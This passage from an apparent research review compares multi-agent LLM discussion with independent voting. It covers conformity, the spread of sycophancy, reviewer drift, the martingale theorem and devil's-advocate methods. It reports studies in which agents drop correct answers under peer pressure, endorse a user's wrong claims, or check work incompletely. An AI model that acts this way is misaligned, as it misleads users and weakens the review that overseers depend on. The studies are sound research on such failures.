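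Conformity in this experiment corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled. Whether it helps depends largely on the peers' answers. About half of the wrong answers that remained after reconsideration came from agents with no correct peer to follow. Hao and colleagues also compared agents whose answers had equal support, counting wrong agents only if at least one peer was right. In that comparison, wrong agents adopted a right answer 33% of the time, and right agents abandoned theirs 24% of the time.

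In a further test, they took agents that had started with a wrong answer and varied how many of their four peers were correct. Accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct peer therefore raised accuracy by only 8.4 percentage points when the other three were wrong, which is a bad sign for a system that relies on one reviewer noticing a fault.

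Of the 487 answers that changed only when agents saw reasoning, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the agents were picking out the good arguments.

Hao and colleagues then constructed arguments for wrong answers and tried them on 500 cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted a peer's wrong answer in 64% of cases when the peer merely stated it, and in 65% when the peer insisted it was correct. Generic text that did not help solve the problem raised this to 78%, and a plausible but mistaken argument raised it to 87%. Plausible arguments were also the most effective on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (37%) and Qwen3-Plus (54%), but DeepSeek adopted the wrong answer less often after generic text than after a bare assertion. An agent that changes its mind only after reading an explanation may therefore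 have responded to the quality of the argument, or just to text that looks like an argument.

In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, unattributed arguments from other models made Llama-3.1-8B switch to a wrong answer on about 36% of questions. Adding a closing line that said the other models agreed raised the figure to 81%. Naming the models did not raise it further. Researchers who show agents a full discussion, including who agrees with whom, would attribute much of the effect of this stated agreement to the arguments.

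### Ten copies of a small model

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested peer discussion among ten copies of the same model. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models took two tests. GSM-Hard consists of school mathematics problems rewritten with large, unusual numbers. The second test, which they call MMLU-Hard, has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Qwen answered 1,017 of the mathematics problems, and every other combination of model and test used 100 questions. They ran each combination three times.

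In the first round, each copy answered alone. In the second and third, it read the other nine copies' answers, their stated confidence and a summary of their reasoning, then kept or revised its own answer. The team's answer was the most common final answer.

Two controls had the same number of rounds. In one, each copy saw only its own previous answer and revised it. In the other, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems, which tests whether extra text is disruptive in itself. A worked solution to a different problem may still demonstrate a useful method, so the text in this second control is not pure noise.

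Bertalanič and Fortuna report three measures of what goes wrong:

- *Adoption of the most common answer* is the share of agents whose answer matches the one most of their peers gave in the previous round.
- *Correct answers lost* is the probability that an agent which was right in one round is wrong in the next.
- *Correct answers outvoted* is the share of questions on which at least one agent has the right answer, minus the share on which the team's final answer is right.

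| Model and test | Adoption | Correct answers lost | Outvoted (points) | Team accuracy: reading peers | Reading irrelevant text | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 73.4% | 6.9% | 5.7 | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral, mathematics | 26.5% | 70.0% | 32.3 | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama, mathematics | 58.4% | 10.9% | 9.3 | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 85.5% | 12.9% | 13.7 | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
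| Ministral, multiple choice | 80.5% | 14.8% | 19.0 | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 70.2% | 21.4% | 24.3 | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

The accuracy figures are the strongest evidence here against peer discussion. Teams that read their peers' answers did worse than the better of the two controls in all six rows, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the two Llama rows. Qwen solved more mathematics problems after reading about irrelevant problems than after reading its peers' attempts at the same problem.

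The loss was worst for Ministral on mathematics. In 100 cases, the team got the right answer when its agents revised alone but the wrong one after discussion. At least one agent had been right in the first round in 96 of those cases. In 56, a majority had been right, so an immediate vote would have produced the right answer.

The three headline measures need careful interpretation. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe adoption as agents abandoning their own reasoning to follow their peers, but the measure also appears to count agents that held the common answer from the start. They define it that way in a follow-up test of a reasoning model, where adoption was 97.4% in a round when only 2.2% of agents changed their answers. Qwen's 85.5% adoption on multiple choice is similarly misleading, because on average 87.2% of its copies already gave the same answer in the first round, before reading their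 peers' answers.

A better measure of convergence is how much more the agents agreed after discussion than after revising alone. On multiple choice, 90.1% of Qwen agents gave the most common answer after discussion, compared with 81.7% after revising alone. On mathematics the figures were 83.5% and 73.0%. Reading peers' responses therefore added 8 to 11 percentage points of agreement, a real effect but much smaller than one would infer from the 85.5% figure.

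Ministral's 70.0% loss of correct answers on mathematics does not show conformity either, because discussion left its agents less united. After discussion, 42.3% gave the most common answer, compared with 55.2% when they revised alone. The extra text seems to have confused them. Qwen's agents lost about as many correct mathematics answers when revising alone (6.2%) as they did after reading their peers' responses (6.9%).

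The gap, or number of outvoted answers, is flawed in a different way because luck can widen it. Ten agents that spread their answers over four options will often include the right one, even if the team didn't know the answer. On multiple choice, the gap was larger for all three models when agents worked alone than after discussion. Llama's was 41.7 points alone and 24.3 points after discussion. Across the six rows, teams with higher adoption also tended to have smaller gaps, although Bertalanič and Fortuna describe adoption as the strongest predictor of the gap.

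Even a limit on answer length can greatly change these measures. When Bertalanič and Fortuna capped Ministral's multiple-choice answers at 350 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), 82% of its answers in the last round of discussion were cut off before stating a choice. Raising the cap to 1,024 tokens increased measured adoption from 19.5% to 80.5% and reduced the accuracy gap between discussion and revising alone from 26.3 points to 3.3.

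Discussion also used between 17,401 and 28,631 tokens per question, from just over twice to 3.4 times as many as revising alone. Almost all of the increase came from reading. Qwen wrote about 2,400 tokens per mathematics problem either way, but discussion increased what it read from 3,060 tokens to 15,812. On multiple choice, a single Qwen agent told to work carefully and check its answer used 619 tokens and reached 66.7%, while ten agents used 17,401 tokens and reached 60.7% after discussion.

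It is unclear how far these results extend to better models. In a smaller test with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, agreement after discussion reached 96.5%, and no team changed its answer between the second and third rounds. No agent lost a correct answer in that last round, but the teams had stopped finding new ones. At least one agent had the right answer on 60% of the problems after discussion, compared with 70% after revising alone, which fits the earlier concern that agreement ends the search. Accuracy was again lower after discussion, at 58.6% compared with 63.0%.

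By contrast, agents running Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, rarely changed their answers. Their accuracy on multiple choice was 90% after discussion and 87% after revising alone; on mathematics it was 72.0% after discussion and 73.6% after revising alone. With 100 questions per test, neither difference is strong evidence. But the results give some reason to doubt that the small models' heavy losses would recur in current systems, most of which reason before they answer.

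### Groups of stronger and weaker models

Discussion might be expected to help a group of different models more than copies of one model, which can add little to each other's answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested this with groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared a majority vote on the agents' first answers with one taken after two rounds of discussion. The questions covered common sense, academic knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics, with 100 questions per test and five repetitions.

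Accuracy fell after discussion in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test. On the common-sense test it fell for all ten groups, by between 0.8 and 8.0 percentage points. The largest fall was on MMLU, from 40.0% to 28.0%, in a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents. But the group with one agent of each kind improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU, and six of the ten groups improved at mathematics. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error.

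Two GPT-4o-mini agents and one weaker Mistral agent became slightly less accurate on all three tests, by at most 2.2 points, even though the stronger model was in the majority. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found mixed results when they combined models. Llama and Ministral agents together reached 62% on mathematics after discussion, well above either model's score in a single-model group. On multiple choice, however, the same mixture reached only 48%, compared with 62% for an all-Ministral group.

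Wynn and colleagues also tracked how individual agents changed their answers. Across the groups, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and agents were most likely to give up a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it. Some of these changes must be due to instability, because the study did not test whether agents would change their answers without seeing others'. Hao and colleagues, by contrast, found more corrections than new errors. One likely reason for the difference is the quality of the peers. An agent surrounded by Mistral-7B, which answered only 34% of the MMLU questions correctly on its own, will see many wrong answers and few right ones.

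Wynn and colleagues then tried to stop agents from abandoning right answers by telling each one that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximize its total payoff. The idea came from studies of political surveys, in which people give less partisan answers to factual questions when paid for accuracy. The agents still changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

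This result fits the theory of informational cascades at least as well as it fits sycophancy, because agents in a cascade already try to answer correctly, so a payoff for correctness gives them no reason to change their behavior. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because the payoff was only a sentence in a prompt and the agents may have ignored it.

Prompting agents to think independently can reduce helpful changes of answer as well as harmful ones. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to follow their peers and prompted the top 20% to think independently. Among these agents, changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, but changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1 points, and accuracy did not measurably improve. The researchers could predict fairly well which agents would follow their peers, but much less well which would be harmed by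 doing so.

### How agreement with a user spreads

The experiments so far begin with an honest disagreement between agents. In *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026), a user endorsed a randomly chosen incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, and six Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each judged whether the user was correct. The models first answered separately. In later rounds, each saw the others' latest verdicts and could change its own. A verdict was a single word, so the models could not exchange reasons.

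In this setting, sycophancy can spread even to models that would have resisted the user. A model that sides with the user adds a vote for the wrong answer, and the other models see that vote without knowing the user prompted it. In the ordinary version of the discussion, accuracy fell from round to round.

Kasprova and colleagues then gave each model a ranking of how sycophantic the others were. They based it on an earlier test of how often each model endorsed a user's wrong answer that it did not give when asked neutrally. With the ranking, accuracy rose over the rounds instead of falling, and the final majority was 10.5 percentage points more accurate than without it. The smallest Llama model improved by 22 points. The sycophancy rankings also did better than random ones, so the gain did not come merely from warning the models that some of their peers were unreliable.

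This setup resembles a panel of reviewers judging a faulty piece of work, with the user as the author agent. When the models saw only each other's verdicts, without rankings, the panel became more likely to accept a false claim. This is reviewer drift, although some models might have changed their verdicts without seeing the others'.

But the user in these experiments was always wrong. A model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%, so the experiments can't show whether the rankings made the models better at telling right claims from wrong ones or just more likely to reject claims. A useful reviewer must also accept sound work, and a warning about sycophantic colleagues could make it dismiss correct approvals.

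### Do assigned reviewers behave the same way?

Most of this evidence concerns peers that answer a question together, and much of it comes from small models. A reviewer could be more or less likely to give in than a peer. It has no answer of its own to defend, and it is usually instructed to look for faults in someone else's work. It may also be able to run tests, which would settle many disputes that peers can only argue about. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines sycophancy differently for debaters and judges. A debater is sycophantic when it abandons a correct answer to match the others, and a judge is sycophantic when it repeats a polished or confident answer despite its errors.

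Records of failed systems show that verification often goes wrong, but not that reviewers drift. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of several multi-agent systems into 14 types. Three concern verification: ending the task too early, checking the result incompletely or not at all, and checking it incorrectly. Each can happen without any exchange between reviewer and author, as when a reviewer checks only that a program compiles. To identify drift, an investigator would also need to know whether the reviewer had raised a valid objection and later dropped it.

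In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The model reviewed each piece, wrote questions for the author, received answers from a separate session of the same model, and reviewed the piece again. Song compared this process with a single review.

The second review led the model to raise more false alarms rather than become more lenient. A single review found 2.64 of the five planted errors on average and raised 5.23 false alarms. Adding the questions, answers and second review brought the totals to 3.03 errors and 8.47 false alarms, or about eight extra false alarms for each extra error found. Song attributes the increase in false alarms to pressure to report something new once the obvious errors have been found. In early trials, the reviewer also began to criticize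 the author's answers instead of the work itself. Some of the false alarms may have been real faults, because Song's matching program counted only the planted errors as correct findings.

Song's experiment could hardly have detected drift, however. Its totals combine the findings of both reviews, so an objection the reviewer had dropped by the second would still count. The second review also took place in a new session, with instructions to look for new errors rather than decide whether earlier objections still stood. The author's answers came from a session that was not trying to get the work approved. The results show that a reviewer asked to keep finding faults will keep reporting them, but a reviewer asked to accept or reject work that an author agent has defended is under a different kind of pressure.

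*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) examined when a reviewer should be able to replace another agent's decision, using two models and two artificial sets of tasks. How often the reviewer corrected a wrong decision or replaced a right one with a wrong one varied substantially across the models and task sets. When the reviewer was given an explicit list of permitted actions, one model still made some right decisions wrong. The other stopped doing so, but it also declined to make useful corrections. Hao and colleagues found a similar trade-off among peers, where the agents that resisted bad influence also resisted good influence.

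Some designers already expect reviewers to drift. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for writing scientific manuscripts, suggests that repeated differences between an AI reviewer's recommendations and the human author's decisions could reveal drift, but leaves the choice of a measure to future work. Disagreement with the author would be an ambiguous signal, because a reviewer that has drifted toward the author's view will disagree less.

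A direct test could combine the before-and-after comparison of error rates described earlier with the control that Hao and colleagues used. After its first verdicts, the reviewer would judge the same work again under three separate conditions: with no new message, with a bare assurance from the author agent, and with the author agent's full defence. Suppose it accepts 20% of the faulty work at first, 30% when it judges again with no new message, and 45% after a bare assurance. Only 15 points of the 25-point rise are then due to the assurance, because judging again accounts for the other 10.

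Such a test should use real faults where possible. Mahmud found that artificial defects in circuit designs concealed how often reviewers missed bugs. If the planted faults are too obvious, a reviewer may hold firm on all of them and still give way on subtler faults that it was less sure about.

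## Group discussion compared with independent votes

Agents agree more after reading each other's answers, but in Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams this usually made the group less accurate than having each agent revise its answer alone. A majority vote on the agents' separate first answers takes less computation than discussion. Discussion is worth the extra computation only if it makes the group right more often than that vote would.

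*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form of peer discussion. In the version that later experiments use, agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own for a fixed number of rounds, and then take a majority vote.

Du and colleagues reported that discussion did better than a single model on six tasks, including reasoning problems, factual questions and choosing chess moves. The single models either reasoned step by step or reflected on their own answers. But discussion also produces more answers to each question, such as 15 when five agents speak in three rounds. The improvement could have come from agents reading one another's reasoning, or just from having more answers to choose from.

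### Separating the answers from the discussion

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated these explanations by recording the majority answer before any discussion. They used five copies of a model and seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two tests) and predicting which of two replies people prefer. They tested three arrangements, in which each agent read all the others' answers, each agent read only some of them, or a central agent combined the answers. Each arrangement ran for two, three and five rounds, making nine variants. For each model, the table shows the variant with the best average.

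| Average accuracy | One agent | Best discussion variant | Majority vote on first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven benchmarks | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | 70.5% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all seven benchmarks | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without arithmetic | 60.2% | 67.4% | 69.7% |

For Qwen, the whole advantage of voting came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99%, a single agent 81.4% and the discussion variant in the table 76%. On the other six benchmarks, discussion and voting were level. For Llama, voting led by 2.3 points even with arithmetic excluded. These comparisons slightly favor discussion, because they use the best of nine variants, chosen after the scores were known. Voting also takes less compute, since it uses only the answers that the agents gave before the discussion.

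Longer discussions did not help. When every Qwen agent read all the other agents' responses, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Results were similar for a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. One agent scored 75.7%, the best discussion variant 94.0% and the vote 94.3%. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from having several answers.

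### The martingale theorem

To explain this, Choi and colleagues prove that in a simplified model of discussion, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves the same way.

In the model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. It states one answer, chosen at random with probability equal to its belief in that answer. It then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it.

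Suppose an agent's weights are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads five answers, each right with probability 0.6. If c of them are right, its new belief is

(3 + c) / (3 + 2 + 5).

On average c is 3, which gives 6/10, or 0.6 again. Any one discussion can still move the agent's belief, which rises 34% of the time, falls 32% of the time and otherwise stays the same. If all five answers are right it reaches 0.8, and if all five are wrong it drops to 0.3.

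An agent's expected belief stays constant because the other agents answer from beliefs like its own, so on average their answers favour the truth exactly as much as it already did. The theorem requires only that the average belief among the agents it reads equals its own, which is true of identical agents when they all read one another. Choi and colleagues also found that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round.

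### What agreement can cost

Discussion can make a group less accurate even when it leaves each agent as accurate as before. A majority vote works because agents make different mistakes, and discussion leads them to make the same ones. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. If discussion brings all five to one answer without improving any of them, the group is right only 60% of the time.

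Even one round of discussion makes the majority less accurate in the theorem's model. If all five agents start with weights of 3 to 2, read the same five answers and then answer again, their majority is right 66.7% of the time. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but their beliefs have all moved in the same direction.

A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic, but the group scored 67% after three rounds in which every agent read all the others' responses. Convergence alone doesn't explain this drop, because full agreement with no change in individual accuracy would have left the group at 81.4%.

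Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, measured the loss of independence more directly, using five copies of Llama-3.1-8B and 250 academic questions. After three rounds of discussion, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions. Five independent answers agreed on a wrong answer for 2.4% of the questions. An operator who accepted every unanimous answer would accept nearly seven times as many wrong answers with discussion as without it.

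Real agents may also correct and spoil answers at different rates, which the theorem does not allow on average. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives what happens if each round corrects a fixed share x of wrong answers and spoils a fixed share y of right ones. Individual accuracy then moves toward

x / (x + y),

wherever it started. If x is 30% and y is 10%, that level is 75%. One round raises the accuracy of agents that start at 60% to 66%, but lowers the accuracy of agents that start at 90% to 84%. This could explain why discussion looks better on hard questions than on easy ones. The shares aren't really fixed, however. Hao and colleagues found that wrong agents corrected themselves far more often when two of their four peers were right than when only one was.

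### Attempts to beat the vote

The theorem assumes that agents are alike and count answers while ignoring reasons. It also needs a fixed list of possible answers, as *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes, so it applies more easily to a reviewer's accept-or-reject decision than to a written list of faults. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), the agents are not alike because one leads and the others send it criticism to incorporate. Dropping an assumption makes improvement possible, but a leader can still accept bad criticism.

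Choi and colleagues tested ways to steer discussion toward correct answers. When they stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right, Qwen's average reached as much as 83.6%, but this rule requires knowing the right answer in advance. They also tried two practical rules, one in which an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous majority and another in which it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. With these rules the average reached at most 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% for a vote with no discussion.

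**Confidence and diverse first answers.** Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, generate extra first answers and start the discussion from a subset containing as many different answers as possible. They also train agents to score their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take account of one another's scores. They report that their methods beat ordinary discussion and majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions.

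If agents are more confident when they are right, weighting answers by confidence can raise their expected belief in the right answer, so that belief is no longer a martingale. In the earlier example, if each right answer added 1.5 to its weight and each wrong answer added 1, the agent's expected belief would rise from 0.6 to about 0.65. Language models are often confident and wrong, so Zhu and colleagues train theirs with a reward for matching confidence to correctness. But a vote can also weight answers by confidence, without any discussion. The fairest test of discussion is therefore to compare it with a confidence-weighted vote among the same trained agents.

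Diverse first answers help most when the right answer is rare. Suppose six of ten candidates give the right answer, and the other four give three different wrong ones. A vote among all ten picks the right answer, but a selection of five that includes every different answer has room for at most two candidates with the right one. If only one candidate in ten is right, the same method can raise the right answer's share to one in five. Zhu and colleagues' proof that diversity helps assumes that a discussion with more distinct first answers is at least as likely to succeed, which is doubtful when most candidates are already right. However, they found that discussion helped more on harder sets of questions, where first answers naturally varied more.

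*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of seven copies of the same model. Four of the six benchmarks asked the agents to judge other models' answers, which is closer to review than answering questions is. The agents discussed each item for up to ten rounds. Discussion beat a majority vote in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lost in six and tied in one.

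Discussion raised scores by an average of only 0.3 percentage points, with changes ranging from a 7.8-point loss to a 4.1-point gain. The individual scores had standard errors of roughly 2 to 8 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only proprietary model tested, improved on all six benchmarks, by 0.8 to 4.1 points, so discussion may help some models more than others.

Hu and colleagues also prove that discussion beats voting, but under strong assumptions. At least one agent must start from the correct interpretation of the question, and agents must weigh each response by how likely it would be under each interpretation. The second assumption implies that agents can recognize good reasoning, which is the ability in doubt. In practice, the groups became nearly unanimous. After two rounds, usually either all seven agents were right or none were.

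Their stopping rule does save computation by ending the discussion when the distribution of correct agents barely changes for two rounds in a row. Discussions stopped after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after all ten. However, the rule depends on how many agents are correct, so an operator would need items with known answers to set it.

**Predicting the crowd's mistake.** Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, try to identify an agent that is right when the majority is wrong. Each agent privately states its own belief and predicts the average belief of its peers. The system then gives the prediction a score,

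S = 1 − the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual shares,

and multiplies the agent's weight by e^(ηS), where η controls how much scores matter. The idea is that an agent that knows the truth may also expect others to make a common mistake, while agents in the majority expect everyone to agree with them.

Suppose four agents choose D and one chooses C, and all five predict that everyone else will choose D. The dissenter has predicted its peers perfectly and scores 1. Each of the others has three peers that chose D and one that chose C, so it scores 1 − (0.25² + 0.25²), or 0.875. The dissenter's weight therefore grows faster. The system squares the weights before deciding, so if nobody changes their mind and η is 1, the dissenter outweighs the other four combined after six rounds.

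This calculation does not depend on C being right, so a mistaken dissenter that correctly predicts the others will disagree with it gains influence in the same way. The proof that the method moves toward the truth assumes the agent that best predicts the others also has the right answer.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on questions that a single agent had consistently failed. That choice puts voting at a disadvantage, because copies of a model tend to repeat its failures, while almost any procedure that changes answers will correct some. With GPT-4o-mini, a majority vote scored 19.0%, the best ordinary discussion 29.6% and the new method 43.3% after three rounds. Liu and colleagues report an average of 49.9% for the new method, but their six benchmark scores average 43.3%. Weighting agents by their stated confidence alone gave 34.0%, so predicting peers did improve the score.

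The test can't show how often the method would turn a correct majority answer into a wrong one. The researchers also deliberately made the agents different, setting most to reproduce common mistakes and telling a minority to think critically. Scores were unstable across rounds. On medical questions, agents running Qwen3-235B scored 69.7% after two rounds, 27.1% after three and 42.3% after five.

### Comparisons at equal computation

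A group that discusses a question uses far more computation than one agent, but one agent could use the same amount by thinking for longer. In the Stanford University preprint *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and a whole team the same total limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and final answer. The questions required combining several facts. The table gives averages over four models and two sets of questions.

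| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Discussion | Separate answers, judge chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, workers complete them in order, and a final agent combines the results. In the discussion, two agents answer the question and criticize each other before another agent gives the final answer. In the last column, a judge picks one of the answers instead of taking a majority vote, so the table does not compare discussion with voting.

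At 100 tokens, neither one agent nor a team could reason usefully. With larger budgets, one agent was on average at least as accurate as any team, including two other designs that Tran and Kiela tested, but its lead over discussion almost disappeared at 10,000 tokens. Teams were sometimes more accurate. For example, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions and a 5,000-token limit, discussion scored 47.0% and one agent 41.9%. Telling the single agent to analyse the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%.

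Systems could use fewer thinking tokens than the limit allowed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the harder questions, the sequential team used about twice as many thinking tokens as one agent under the same 1,000-token limit but was less accurate.

Tran and Kiela explain their results with the data processing inequality from information theory. A message that an agent writes from a text can't contain more information about the answer than the text does. An ideal reader of the full text will therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models don't use everything they read, so Tran and Kiela predicted that teams would do better than a single agent when that agent used its input poorly.

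They tested this by corrupting the input to Qwen3-30B, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 70% of the input's tokens with a mask symbol or random tokens, the sequential team beat the single agent, but at 30% the single agent was ahead. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not give the team a clear advantage at any level. The sequential team passed work along a chain, with no discussion or vote, so this result supports breaking a garbled problem into steps more than discussing it.

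Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies, including those by Choi and colleagues and Tran and Kiela. Multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 123 cases where the study also reported a comparison with several pooled answers, but in 53 of those cases they did not beat the pooled answers. Across 474 comparisons with pooled answers or matched budgets, multi-agent systems were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average. Six of the nine studies began as sceptical audits, so this average doesn't describe the whole field.

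In the experiment with five Llama agents, discussion scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but discussion used about 40% more tokens.

### When agents know different things

The case for discussion is stronger when agents hold different information, because a vote can't combine facts that no voter has seen together. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by asking five agents to choose one of four candidates. All five saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, but each saw only two of the six facts that favoured the right one.

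Discussion raised accuracy to 18.2%, from 7.7% for a vote. Random guessing would have scored 25%, and one agent that saw all the facts scored 92.5%. The agents all mentioned every private fact they had in only 6% of cases. An agent whose four peers had also chosen the wrong candidate abandoned that choice 4% of the time after reading their messages, compared with 63% after reading messages about unrelated cases.

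A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, did even worse in a test of 50 cases. It got every case right when one agent had all the facts, but none right when the facts were split between agents. A system of specialist reviewers, such as Cloudflare's, is therefore safer if it gives one agent all the underlying evidence than if it relies on the specialists to share it in discussion. This is possible only if the evidence fits in that agent's context.

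### Does mixing models restore independence?

Copies of a model share its blind spots, and one possible remedy is to combine different models. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the correlation between agents' correctness, which is 0 if one agent's correctness doesn't predict another's and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Combining the models reduced the correlation by 0.175, but the majority vote became only 0.3 points more accurate.

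A simple calculation shows why the gain can be so small. Suppose five agents are each right 60% of the time. With probability r they all share one verdict, and otherwise they judge independently, which makes the correlation between any two of them r. Their majority is right with probability

0.600r + 0.683(1 − r).

Lowering r by 0.175 adds only 1.4 percentage points, too little to detect reliably with the 250 questions in that experiment. If each agent were right 80% of the time, the same reduction would add 2.5 points.

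Replacing copies of a model with different models can also lower accuracy if the replacements are too weak. Suppose three copies of a model are each right 80% of the time, and they share a verdict half the time and judge independently the other half. Their majority vote is correct 84.8% of the time. Replacing two of the copies with independent models that are right 75% of the time raises the majority's accuracy to 86.3%. If the replacements are right only 70% of the time, it falls to 82.6%.

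Different instructions may produce as much useful variety as different models. Liu and colleagues' method averaged 39.5% with a mixture of GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and 40.2% when agents running one model had different personas. The mixture scored higher on medical questions (38.7% compared with 23.2%) but lower on questions about common misconceptions (37.2% compared with 46.2%). In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, Qwen agents with different personas scored 84.2% on medical questions after two rounds of discussion, slightly above the 82.4% for a vote. On school mathematics, the vote scored 93.7% and the best discussion variant scored 89.0%.

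Two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so they may also make the same errors. Designers can check for this by giving both models work with known faults. If one reviewer accepts 20% of the faulty items and the other accepts 30%, both would accept about 6% if their errors were independent. If both accept 15%, the second reviewer is approving three-quarters of the faulty items that the first one missed, so its approval is much weaker evidence than its 30% error rate suggests.

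## Assigned dissent and genuine dissent

Designers who want to keep reviewers from settling on one verdict can instruct one of them to disagree. This takes only a line in an agent's instructions and guarantees an objection. But an assigned objection is weaker evidence of a fault than one from an agent that read the work and judged it faulty.

The reviewer in the earlier example rejects 80% of faulty work and 10% of sound work, so its rejection multiplies the odds that the work is faulty by 8. A reviewer told to object to everything rejects all work, faulty or sound, so the fact that it objected leaves the odds unchanged. Only the content of its objection can help, by naming a fault that someone can confirm or by making another agent look again.

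An agent's dissent is genuine when its own reading led it to a different verdict, and assigned when someone told it to object. Researchers compared the two in people long before anyone tried either with language models.

### Groupthink and the devil's advocate

Much of the case for assigning a dissenter comes from Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale University, who published *Victims of Groupthink* in 1972. Janis used "groupthink" to mean that members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. His main cases were failures of American policy, including the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Kennedy administration's 1961 invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, had doubts about the invasion but ended up playing them down.

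Janis recommended that leaders hold back their opinions, that several independent groups work on the same problem, and that a different member play devil's advocate at each meeting. Kennedy took similar steps in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when he brought in outside experts, split his advisers into smaller groups and stayed away from some meetings.

A few well-known successes and failures can't show how often close-knit groups decide badly, and later research gave Janis only partial support. Park reviewed the field in 1990 and found just 16 empirical studies, none of which showed a significant overall effect of cohesiveness, the condition Janis thought most important. Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that newer historical evidence weakened two of the main cases, because Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had sought more outside advice than Janis supposed. Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the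 symptoms of groupthink appear even without the conditions Janis listed. Baron's version is easier to apply to AI agents, which can converge without friendship or loyalty.

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth writes in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) that the Catholic Church created the role of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and abolished it in its traditional form in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it instead heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud and believed the case he made against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant.

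### Experiments on role-played dissent

Management researchers have tested two ways of building conflict into a decision. In devil's advocacy, someone criticizes a proposed plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, someone also offers a counterproposal, usually based on opposite assumptions, and the group debates both plans.

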